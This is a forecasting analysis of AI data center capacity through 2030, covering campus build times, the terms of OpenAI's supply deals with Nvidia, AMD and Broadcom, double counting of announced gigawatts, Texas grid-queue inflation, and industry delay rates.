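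The best argument for faster construction elsewhere is that many companies have adopted parts of the method used at Colossus. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas found 59 American data center projects with plans to generate their own power, with about 90 gigawatts of combined capacity. Developers announced 92% of that capacity after the start of 2025. Much of the equipment comes in small factory-built units. The Shackelford site is due to get 620 gas engines, and Meta's El Paso site is due to get 813 smaller generators. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Colossus 1 made a much shorter schedule at Abilene plausible.

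So far, these plans have produced little electricity. By mid-2026, about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation was running across all 59 projects, and xAI owned or rented three quarters of it. Thomas expected around 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027. Even 13 gigawatts would be only a seventh of the planned total. Prometheus was also delayed, because its finished tents had to wait for their gas plants.

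Turbines will also be harder to get for companies that start later. In 2025 xAI accounted for 67% of the order book of Solaris, a turbine rental company. Solaris expected to have 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, but xAI had more than that in Southaven by May 2026, apparently because it also got turbines from several other suppliers. The plaintiffs counted 27 of GE Vernova's TM2500 turbines there, each of which produces about 35 megawatts. GE Vernova has shipped a little over 350 of them worldwide, so this one site had nearly 8% of the total. A 5-gigawatt campus powered only by this model would need more than 140, or about 40% of all those shipped.

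Other builders already have trouble finding equipment. Crusoe's chief executive said the company had bought all the turbines it could get. It then ordered 29 from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold a power generator, with first deliveries due in 2027. Some new turbines ordered now would not arrive until after 2029. Manufacturers are expanding, and Boom hopes to make 4 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030, but much of that new supply would come too late for a campus that has to be running by 2030.

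Power plant permits are much easier to get in some states than in others. Texas approved a 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene within six days, and Ohio has a 45-day process for on-site plants. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 megawatts of gas engines. Other companies may be unable to do what xAI did in Mississippi if the October ruling stands, at least with turbines kept on trailers to avoid a permit.

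Ordinary construction seems to be getting faster. SynMax, a company that sells construction data, found that the median time to complete a data center fell by five months in 2025. It left the most hurried projects out of the median, so the improvement doesn't come from a few sites like Colossus. SynMax has a commercial interest in telling customers that their old forecasts are out of date, but five months is believable and much smaller than xAI's lead over Abilene.

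### Build times for a campus of 2 to 5 gigawatts

Three years from land clearing is a reasonable starting estimate for a 2-gigawatt campus. Hyperion should take about that long to reach nearly 2 gigawatts, while New Carlisle will need four years to reach 2.3. Colossus 2 is on course to pass 2 gigawatts in two years. If the developer has its own power equipment on order and a permit to run it, a forecaster could shorten the estimate by about half a year and keep two years as the fast end of the range. If the developer has neither the equipment nor a grid connection, the forecaster has little reason to shorten it.

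Build time determines which campuses can count toward a 2030 forecast. A 200-day training run that ends in 2030 has to begin by mid-June of that year. A 2-gigawatt campus would have to break ground by mid-2027 on a three-year schedule, by the end of 2027 on the shortened one, and by mid-2028 at xAI's pace.

A new site would take a little over four years to reach 5 gigawatts at the rate Colossus 2 has grown since October 2025, about 110 megawatts of facility power a month. It would therefore have to have broken ground by about spring 2026. A company could go faster by working on more buildings at once, as Amazon did when it opened seven together at New Carlisle, but it would also need to get turbines or grid power several times faster than xAI has. For single campuses of 5 gigawatts in 2030, forecasters should therefore look mainly at sites already under construction, such as Hyperion.

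## What the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply deals commit the parties to

OpenAI's autumn 2025 supply deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom totaled 26 gigawatts of chips. The published terms include a binding purchase of only one gigawatt, from AMD.

| | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline size | At least 10 GW | 6 GW | 10 GW |
| Legal form in 2025 | Letter of intent | Purchase agreement and share warrant | Term sheet for the racks; agreements on developing and supplying the chips |
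| Binding purchase disclosed | None | 1 GW | None |
| First deliveries | First GW in second half of 2026 | First GW to begin in second half of 2026 | Racks to start in second half of 2026 |
| End date | None | None for purchases; warrant expires 5 October 2030 | End of 2029 (target) |
| Who could withdraw | Either party | OpenAI after the first GW; AMD for cause | Probably either party, from the term sheet |
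| Position in late 2026 | $30 billion stake in OpenAI and a guarantee for leases in Ohio | First systems going out; full gigawatt unlikely before 2027 | Start due by the end of the year |

### Nvidia

Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have paid for its shares in OpenAI in stages. Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* describes an initial $10 billion payment, with further payments as OpenAI reached each gigawatt. OpenAI planned to start with a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

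Nvidia soon cautioned investors against relying on the deal, writing in a quarterly report quoted by Wccftech that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI. On 2 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage, according to Fortune (2025).

Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI shrank early in 2026 to a $30 billion equity stake. OpenAI can presumably spend that money on salaries or research as easily as on data centers, so the stake is weaker evidence of future gigawatts than the staged payments would have been.

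Nvidia's largest commitment to OpenAI's data centers is now an August 2026 agreement to cover part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at SB Energy's Ohio campus if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the cap at $105 billion for leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and the amount grows as SB Energy completes each phase. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

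Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI pays its bills, though some press reports made it sound like a purchase. *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, says Nvidia agreed to spend up to $105 billion. Nvidia had considered guaranteeing $250 billion before cutting the figure to under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia is also putting cash into the project, but only $1.5 billion, through an investment in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

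Reports also differ on the size of the campus. Deccan Chronicle gives roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, while Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives 10 gigawatts, with Nvidia backing the first 5. The two figures probably describe the same plan, the first in IT power and the second in facility power. Nvidia's filing lists a guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts of IT power and an option to back another 3.8, or about 8 in all. The ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) would then be 1.25 for the whole campus (10/8) and 1.18 for the guaranteed part (5/4.25).

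The Ohio agreement specifies much of what the letter of intent left open, including a site, a landlord, a quantity of IT power and a rough date for the first phase. It is also smaller, since Nvidia has guaranteed leases on less than half of the original ten gigawatts. Nvidia alone decides whether to back the rest of the campus.

Most of the site's capacity will come online too late to count in a 2030 forecast. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029. If the campus has 800 megawatts at the end of 2028 and grows steadily, without delays, to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2032, it will have about 3.5 gigawatts of IT power in mid-2030.

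### Whether the first Nvidia gigawatt arrived

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Vera Rubin rack system had shipped. Tech Times had written in June that OpenAI would receive systems that fall, so OpenAI probably received some of them, though it is much less likely to have received a full gigawatt.

Nvidia's sales give a rough check. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Rubin's first-quarter revenue at $20 billion across all customers. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a complete data center at $30 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting Cleanview's figure of about $10 billion for a building with a power supply leaves about $20 billion for chips and related equipment.

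ServerNews' *OpenAI рассматривает аренду кампуса ЦОД в Огайо мощностью 10 ГВт* (2026) gives a higher estimate of $500 billion or more for the whole Ohio campus, or at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting the $19.2 billion that Crusoe's chief executive gave for everything except chips leaves about $31 billion per gigawatt for chips. On these figures, the Rubin systems sold by 25 October would fill between two thirds of a gigawatt and one gigawatt. OpenAI would have needed to receive nearly all of them to have its first gigawatt by then.

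OpenAI also had few places to put Rubin systems, since Abilene has Blackwell chips and the other American Stargate sites weren't open yet. It could be using Rubin systems in data centers that Microsoft or another cloud company runs, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that a whole gigawatt was running by the end of 2026.

### AMD

AMD is the only one of the three suppliers with a disclosed purchase commitment from OpenAI. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI agreed to buy one gigawatt of MI450 series chips, either directly or through other companies. The remaining five gigawatts are optional.

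AMD gave OpenAI a strong reason to buy its chips by issuing it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first batch of shares vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last requires OpenAI or its partners to have bought all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600. OpenAI disclosed that vesting also depends on OpenAI meeting technical and commercial milestones.

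At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, an average of $16 billion per gigawatt. That is at least half of what a gigawatt of chips costs by the estimates above. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a discount for tax purposes, and it does seem to be a very large rebate that AMD is offering in shares.

The rebate depends on AMD's share price, so it is poor protection against a downturn. If demand for AI falls, AMD's shares will probably fall too, and the later batches might never vest. OpenAI would then lose its discount at about the time it could least afford the chips.

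The warrant also sets a deadline, which the announcement did not. OpenAI loses any shares that haven't vested by 5 October 2030, so it has a reason to buy all six gigawatts by then. But a 200-day training run would have to start by mid-June to finish in 2030, nearly four months before the deadline. Full vesting also depends on OpenAI buying the chips, which can then sit in a warehouse for months before anyone switches them on.

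AMD removed the vesting schedule from the published copy of the warrant, so outsiders can't tell how many shares vest with each gigawatt. They may still learn when the first batch vests, since AMD would probably have to account for it. The vesting would be good evidence that AMD had delivered the first gigawatt.

Deliveries have apparently begun. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported in early November that customers were deploying the MI455X, which seems to belong to the series OpenAI ordered, and Helios, the rack system built around it. But AMD's data center revenue for the quarter was $8.5 billion, including sales of ordinary server processors. Even if all of that revenue had come from OpenAI, it would pay for less than half a gigawatt at the chip costs estimated for Nvidia.

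The last quarter of 2026 is unlikely to make up the difference. AMD expected total revenue of about $17 billion, up from $13.4 billion (박, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*, 2026). The increase would pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt. The same article reports that Meta is testing early Helios systems, so OpenAI isn't the only customer waiting. Supply limits were a main topic of AMD's November call with analysts (东方财富网, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会*, 2026). AMD may therefore have met its promise to begin the first gigawatt in 2026, but it probably won't finish until well into 2027.

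### Broadcom

The Broadcom deal has the clearest end date and the least public detail about obligations. OpenAI designs the chips, and Broadcom helps develop them and supplies the racks and networking. Verdict calls the document covering the racks a term sheet, while OpenAI's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), refers to "agreements for the co-development and supply" of the chips. Both can be right if the companies have a contract to develop and make the chips but only an outline for installing ten gigawatts of them. Neither source gives a minimum order or a penalty for stopping.

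The late 2026 start and end-of-2029 completion dates are both targets. Installing ten gigawatts in that time would take about 3 gigawatts a year, more than twice the rate at which Colossus 2 has grown. That pace isn't impossible, because OpenAI could spread the racks over many sites, but it would need land and electricity for all of them. The chip is also a new design that OpenAI has never installed at this scale. A problem with the chip could delay every site planned around it, though OpenAI might be able to fill some of those sites with Nvidia or AMD chips instead.

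### Chips without a site

A forecaster can learn from a supply deal who might make the chips, but the deal doesn't cover most of what a data center needs. None of the three deals named sites for the full quantity or secured the electricity. AMD's warrant also lets other companies buy chips on OpenAI's behalf, so the buyer may be a cloud provider that hasn't yet agreed to anything.

Nvidia's August guarantee of a customer's rent for 20 years is an attempt to deal with this problem. In its quarterly report, Nvidia calls securing land, power and the building shell "a critical phase" of AI construction. The guarantee suggests that Nvidia's sales depend on customers having powered sites for the chips, as well as on how many chips it can make.

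The Ohio agreement also makes it harder to find room for AMD's and Broadcom's chips, because that site is reserved almost entirely for Nvidia. Apart from Abilene, which already has Nvidia chips, OpenAI's other American Stargate sites have plans for about 8 gigawatts of facility power, or roughly 6 gigawatts of IT power. The AMD and Broadcom deals total 16 gigawatts, so OpenAI would have to find other sites or partners for most of that even if it put no more Nvidia chips at those sites.

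### When suppliers invest in their customers

A common objection to these deals is that the supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. This makes the supplier's sales look larger than they would if the customer had to raise all its money elsewhere. Tech Times calls this "circular financing" and considers it the real legacy of the Nvidia deal.

Under the original plan, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion for each gigawatt, a third to a half of the estimated cost of the chips. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it could have invested that much and still taken in more from the chips than it spent. A supplier with such high margins can support many orders that banks might refuse to finance.

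Nvidia supports its customers in other ways. By July 2026 it had promised $36 billion to cloud companies that buy its equipment, an obligation that shrinks as they rent the computing to others. It also had $20 billion in future data center leases that it expects to pass on to others. If demand weakened, Nvidia could be left paying for computing and buildings it had expected others to use.

Nvidia's investments can't explain most of its sales. In the six months to 26 July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies and had revenue of about $178 billion. If all of that investment had come back as orders, it would account for 24% of sales. The true share is probably lower, because some of the money went to companies that aren't large customers.

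Critics charge that the suppliers are inventing sales. Defenders of the deals have a good answer, which is that payments tied to milestones follow real deployment. Nvidia would have paid most of its $100 billion after gigawatts of capacity were installed, and OpenAI earns AMD shares only by taking delivery of chips. But Nvidia and OpenAI dropped their payment schedule before OpenAI could have reached the first gigawatt.

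Whether a chip is running matters more to a forecast of training compute than who paid for it. An investor may care that Nvidia subsidized an order, but the chips can train a model either way. Supplier support could disappear quickly, however. Nvidia and AMD can afford this support while their sales and share prices are high. A fall in AI spending would reduce both, putting the planned campuses that depend on their help at risk at the same time.

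Nvidia's purchase commitments to its own suppliers are better evidence that the chips will exist. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory and manufacturing. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them before it places firm orders, but it has much more to lose than it did under the letter to OpenAI. About $267 billion falls due by January 2029. The remaining $12 billion is weak evidence about chip supply in 2030, because few companies would order that far ahead even if they expected to keep growing.

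### From contract terms to probabilities

A forecaster can turn these terms into rough probabilities. The ones below are judgments, and they are for capacity running by mid-June 2030.

| Capacity | Strongest commitment | Chance of running by mid-June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's first gigawatt | Binding purchase | 90% |
| First 800 MW in Ohio | 20-year lease and Nvidia's guarantee | 80% |
| All 4.25 GW that Nvidia has backed in Ohio | Leases that begin as each phase opens | 30% |
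| All 6 GW from AMD | Share warrant | 20% |
| All 10 GW from Broadcom | Term sheet and supply agreements of unknown size | 10% |

The binding purchase deserves a high figure because AMD has started shipping and OpenAI has more than three years to install the chips. The first part of the Ohio campus has less time to spare, though if it is due at the end of 2028, it could open 18 months late and still count. ServerNews reported during the negotiations that OpenAI would start paying only once the site was running, so SB Energy and its lenders carry more of the risk during construction. The lease is better evidence that OpenAI will use the building than that the building will open on time.

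The chance of getting all 4.25 gigawatts is much lower because even steady construction would leave the site at about 3.5 by mid-2030. The possible discount on AMD's optional gigawatts is large enough to matter, but it depends on AMD's share price, and OpenAI needs somewhere to put the chips. Broadcom's term sheet gets the lowest probability because its end-of-2029 target leaves less than half a year for delays and the deal requires the most new capacity.

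Nvidia's original letter of intent should now add nothing to a forecast beyond what the Ohio agreement covers, because the companies have changed the terms and dropped the original plan. In September 2025 it was reasonable to give the full ten gigawatts a small chance, since letters of intent sometimes become contracts.

These probabilities apply to the full quantity in each row. Multiplying Broadcom's ten gigawatts by 10% would give too low an estimate, because a deal that falls short may still produce two or three gigawatts. The outcomes are also linked, because all of these projects depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. If OpenAI has trouble raising money, it could cut its orders from AMD and Broadcom in the same year that its leases in Ohio start to fall behind.

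## When the same gigawatt is counted more than once

The 26 gigawatts of chips in OpenAI's supply deals need data centers to run in, and OpenAI and its partners have announced many of the likely sites separately. A forecaster who adds the gigawatts in the chip deals to those at the announced sites therefore counts some capacity twice. Double counting is common because several companies work on each large data center, and any of them may announce it.

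### The layers of one project

A land developer secures the site, and a power supplier provides the electricity. Another company may own the building. A cloud company fills it with chips from a chip maker and rents the computing power to an AI developer.

The Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 is a well-documented example. OpenAI (2026) and NVIDIA (2026) announced it separately on the same day.

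| Layer | Organization | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Land | US Department of Energy (part of the site) | None |
| Power | SB Energy (power plants), AEP Ohio (transmission lines) | At least 10 GW of generation |
| Building | SB Energy | 10 GW campus |
| Chips | Nvidia | 4.25 GW of IT power, with an option on 3.75 GW more |
| AI developer | OpenAI | About 8 GW of IT power |

SB Energy and its parent SoftBank had announced their plans for the campus by March, when it had no confirmed tenant, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. A list compiled from press releases could therefore count the campus once under SoftBank and again under OpenAI. Adding SB Energy's 10 gigawatts, Nvidia's 8 and OpenAI's 8 would give 26 gigawatts for a site that will have at most 8 gigawatts of IT power.

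### A rule for merging announcements

Counting capacity at one layer only, preferably the identified site, avoids this double counting. Two announcements that share an address describe the same place, and a forecaster can check the site against permits and satellite images. Chips also need a building before they can run. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in its 2027 fiscal year but has said the timing depends on land, power and building shells, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

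Counting chips also overstates power capacity over long periods. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the Ohio campus as housing several generations of chips over 20 years. Adding up all the chips sold for it would count the same power supply several times.

A forecaster can record the site, owner, user, chip supplier and type of power for each announcement, then merge the entries that share a site. The forecaster can then match cloud contracts and chip deals to those sites where possible, and list the rest separately as capacity without a known site.

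A site should also meet some minimum standard before it counts. In their SemiAnalysis piece *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) consider a project past its riskiest stage once the developer has at least two of land, a power source and permits.

The rule misses some real capacity because AI developers also rent computing in data centers that outsiders haven't linked to them. Epoch AI notes that these arrangements are often secret.

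### OpenAI's announcements side by side

| Layer | Announcement | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | 10 GW in 2025; about 12 GW by August 2026 |
| Chips | AMD | 6 GW |
| Chips | Broadcom | 10 GW |
| Chips | Cerebras | 0.75 GW |
| Sites | Seven US Stargate sites | About 9.6 GW of facility power |
| Sites | Georgia | 3.2 GW |
| Sites | Ohio | About 8 GW of IT power |
| Sites | United Arab Emirates, Norway and Argentina | Up to 2 GW |
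| Cloud contracts | Oracle | 6 GW |
| Cloud contracts | Amazon | $138 billion, including 2 GW of Trainium chips |
| Cloud contracts | Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Cloud contracts | CoreWeave | $22.4 billion |
| Overall target | OpenAI | 30 GW by 2030 |

Tom's Hardware reported the deal with Cerebras, a smaller chip maker. Collins (2026) reported the Georgia site in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* (2025) lists the foreign sites and CoreWeave's contracts. The figures for the other three cloud companies come from 鲍 and 张.

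All the figures given in gigawatts add up to about 60, counting Nvidia's as 12, or 90 with OpenAI's target included. Smaller totals can also count the same gigawatt twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* put the agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave at more than 20 gigawatts. Nvidia's 10, AMD's 6 and Oracle's original 4.5 already make 20.5, so the total seems to count Oracle's data centers separately from the chips that will fill them.

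Company announcements show some of the overlap. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described the 4.5 gigawatts as additional Stargate capacity, and OpenAI later named sites for it. Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of the seven Stargate sites. Those five have 8.1 gigawatts of planned facility power, or 5.8 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, which is close to the 6 gigawatts in Oracle's contracts. The contracts and the five sites therefore almost certainly cover the same capacity.

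Nvidia's total also includes part of the Ohio campus. Nvidia counted about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned commitments from OpenAI, which would rise to about 16 if it backed the remaining 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio, so the first 4.25 gigawatts there must already be part of the 12.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that Stargate had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, so the name doesn't help to tell the rest apart.

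### A low and a high total

The low total is based on full overlap, meaning that chips from the announced deals fill every named site and supply every cloud contract. The high total is based on sites and contracts using other chips wherever the published statements don't rule that out. This second assumption has some support, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the Nvidia partnership "complements" its work with Microsoft, Oracle and the Stargate partners.

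| Capacity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras and Amazon | 30.75 GW | 30.75 GW |
| Rest of the Ohio campus | – | 3.75 GW |
| Six US Stargate sites other than Abilene | – | 6 GW |
| Georgia | – | 3.2 GW |
| Foreign sites | – | 2 GW |
| Cloud contracts stated only in dollars | – | 4.7 GW |
| **Total** | **about 31 GW** | **about 50 GW** |

Abilene adds nothing to the high total because it already has Nvidia chips. The last row covers $310 billion of contracts with Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon. The Amazon contract is an earlier $38 billion agreement for Nvidia chips. At the price per gigawatt in Oracle's original five-year contract, the $310 billion would pay for about 4.7 gigawatts.

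The true total is probably much closer to the low total. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI is targeting 30 gigawatts by 2030, which is nearly the capacity covered by the chip deals alone. If the target refers to facility power, it leaves only 21 to 25 gigawatts for IT equipment, and some of the chips would have to arrive after 2030 or not at all.

OpenAI's budget also points to the low total. OpenAI has raised its projected spending on computing through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). Oracle's price works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, spending $750 billion from 2026 through 2030 would let OpenAI grow steadily from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 (Quartz, 2026) to about 34 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Reaching 50 gigawatts would cost nearly $1 trillion. Other suppliers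 may charge less than Oracle, but the high total would require a much larger budget or much lower prices.

Both totals include optional orders at full size, so neither is a forecast. The American sites OpenAI has named have about 18 gigawatts of planned IT power, even if we count all 8 gigawatts in Ohio and treat the Georgia figure as IT power. OpenAI's chip commitments come to about 34.5 gigawatts if we include the whole Ohio campus. More than 16 gigawatts of chips would therefore have to go to foreign sites, rented clouds or American sites that OpenAI hasn't named.

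### Units, phases and tenants

A list that includes each project only once can still have the wrong total if it mixes facility power with IT power. Converge Digest's tracker lists 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene and 1.4 for the Shackelford County site in the same column, but the first figure is facility power and the second is IT power. Shackelford therefore looks only slightly larger, when it is due to have 70% more IT power than Abilene. Shackelford's facility power is about 2 gigawatts, and a forecaster who mistook that for IT power would overstate the site's computing capacity by more than 40%.

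Generating capacity is a third measure. The 10 gigawatts in Deutscher's report of the Ohio lease is new generating capacity, according to Nvidia's announcement. A site usually needs more generating capacity than it draws, because some units will be down for maintenance, so 10 gigawatts is best treated as an upper limit on facility power.

Another error is to add a first phase to the full plan that contains it. Ohio's first 800 megawatts are part of the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia has backed, which are part of OpenAI's 8 gigawatts. Adding all three gives about 13 gigawatts instead of 8. The campus in the United Arab Emirates could be miscounted in the same way, because its initial 200 megawatts are part of a 1-gigawatt first phase, which is part of a 5-gigawatt plan. Contract figures can also overlap. Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts in 2025 did not include Abilene, but the 6 gigawatts reported in 2026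 is the total.

Forecasters can also credit one site to both its owner and its tenant. Abilene belongs in Oracle's total in a count of who owns the chips, and in OpenAI's in a count of who can train on them. A forecast of training runs should credit the tenant. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave make the tenant harder to identify. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress said these companies would have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. She also said that larger cloud companies rent from them to supplement their own data centers. The same chips could therefore be counted under CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI.

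Capacity can also be counted twice when a site changes tenants. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and that Microsoft had taken the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A list that included both OpenAI's old plan and Microsoft's new one would count those 900 megawatts twice.

### Duplicate requests for grid power

Some forecasters use grid queues, the lists of customers waiting for a connection, to estimate future capacity. A developer that wants one data center may apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first. Each request enters the queue at full size, so one planned gigawatt can appear as three or four. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the largest operators normally hold land in several places and quietly abandon the sites they don't use.

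Requests to connect large users to the Texas grid have grown faster than anyone could build. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had 63 gigawatts of these requests at the end of 2024 and about 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media. In April 2026 it was assessing more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 gigawatts as phantom data center demand. That isn't necessarily all duplicates, because speculators with no customer or financing also file requests.

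ERCOT's own figures for that month suggest a similar share. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives this breakdown:

| Stage, April 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW |
| Under review | 93.7 GW |
| Met the study requirements | 22 GW |
| Approved to connect but not running | 3.2 GW |
| Running | 5.9 GW |
| **Total** | **445.8 GW** |

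The first two rows add up to about 415 gigawatts, which is probably the "more than 410" that Knuhtsen and colleagues cite.

Application fees and proof of land control make duplicate requests more expensive. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to document their control of the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept power cuts when the grid is short of electricity. The fee is tiny compared with the roughly $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center, so the land requirement probably does more to discourage duplicates.

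ERCOT's new process requires much more money from applicants. According to Enverus, an energy data company, they must put up $50,000 in security per megawatt. A developer with five one-gigawatt requests would therefore need $250 million and would have good reason to drop the weaker ones. ERCOT will assess applicants in groups, starting with Batch Zero. Enverus expected 55 projects totaling 21.7 gigawatts to qualify for Batch Zero and another 37 gigawatts to wait for later batches. Together that is about 13% of the 438 gigawatts ERCOT was tracking when it announced the process.

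Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after the law took effect, but *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported that the queue still reached an estimated 474 gigawatts by August. That month the governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center request. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that developers who don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid. Disclosure should make duplicates easier to find, since one company can apply through several subsidiaries. But the audit also delayed Batch Zero, whose results Mondaq had expected in January 2027. Forecasters would learn from those results how much power ERCOT can supply to each project from 2028 to 2032.

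### When overlap matters

Double counting distorts regional and national totals the most. ERCOT considers its own demand forecasts wrong because of the large number of data center requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). The main announcements of 2025 add up to about 45 gigawatts, of which 36 are OpenAI's, with 10 for Stargate and 26 for chips. If those chips fill the Stargate sites, 10 gigawatts have been counted twice and the total falls to about 35.

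Double counting has little effect on an estimate of the largest single campus. The Ohio campus is the same size however many companies announce it, and a developer's duplicate grid requests are for other locations. Mistakes about units and phases still matter. For example, reading the Ohio campus's 10 gigawatts as IT power overstates its IT power by a quarter.

A forecaster estimating a training run spread across several campuses has to add up all the sites that one developer can use, so overlapping announcements can inflate the total. Counting both Oracle's 6-gigawatt contract and the five sites that fulfill it, for example, would roughly double the capacity OpenAI appears to have from Oracle.

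## Delay and cancellation rates across the industry

Some announced data centers will open late or never. All five large sites that Epoch AI forecast in 2025 missed their dates. Figures from three research firms cover much larger samples but seem to contradict one another. In early 2026 Sightline Climate expected 30–50% of the year's new capacity to be late. SynMax found that nearly 40% of American sites were more than three months behind schedule, but by June SemiAnalysis had barely changed its forecast for the year. All three firms sell data about data centers, so each stands to gain from casting doubt on other people's numbers.

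### What each firm measured

| Firm | Published | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | February 2026 | 110 projects due in 2025 | Opening slipped into 2026 | 26% |
| Sightline | February 2026 | About 140 projects due in 2026, 16 GW | Not open by the end of 2026 | 30–50% expected |
| SynMax | Spring 2026 | US sites due in 2026 | More than three months behind the stated date | Nearly 40% |
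| SynMax | Mid-2026 | 168 projects due by June 2026, 11 GW | Not open on the reported date | Half the capacity |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | Large operators' own sites in North America | Change in its year-end forecast over six months | About 1% |

Sightline's database holds 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts announced since January 2024, according to Latitude Media. Sightline's 26% delay figure for 2025 may understate how often dates moved, because Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that another 10% of projects quietly revised their target dates. Latitude Media and Semafor describe the 26% as a share of projects, but a Sightline Climate press release (2026) calls it a share of capacity. The two shares could differ a good deal if large projects slip more often than small ones.

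The 2026 figure is a prediction based mostly on how far construction had progressed. Of the 16 gigawatts due that year, about 5 were under construction in February and 11 had only been announced. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* gives Sightline's total for 2025 as nearly 6 gigawatts, a record, so the forecast still implies growth in 2026 even if half of the planned capacity comes late.

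In July, Patrizio (2026) reported the same 30–50% range in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, citing another firm, Currence. Currence also counted 777 projects totaling 190 gigawatts announced since 2024, with 16 gigawatts due in 2026 and 5 gigawatts under construction. These figures match the earlier ones too closely to come from a separate survey, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as confirmation.

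SynMax checks satellite images for cleared land and foundations, then compares the progress with the developer's stated date. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, relaying a Financial Times story, gives the Shackelford County site as an example. The site's first delivery was due in the second half of 2026, but in early April only one of six cleared plots showed any building work. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy replied that their sites were on schedule. Epoch AI has since put Shackelford's first building at August 2027, which supports SynMax's assessment.

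Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that SemiAnalysis's forecast of year-end capacity had changed by about 1% for data centers that large operators build themselves, and by less than 5% for space that they and others lease from developers. Such small changes don't show that the forecast was accurate. They also don't show that the projects are on time, because SemiAnalysis allows for delays when it sets its dates, and early sites can offset late ones in the total.

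### Which projects belong in the count

Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to Sightline's denominator. They argue that its sample consists mostly of large, well-publicized projects, many from developers who have never built a data center, and misses much of what experienced companies are building. By their count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States.

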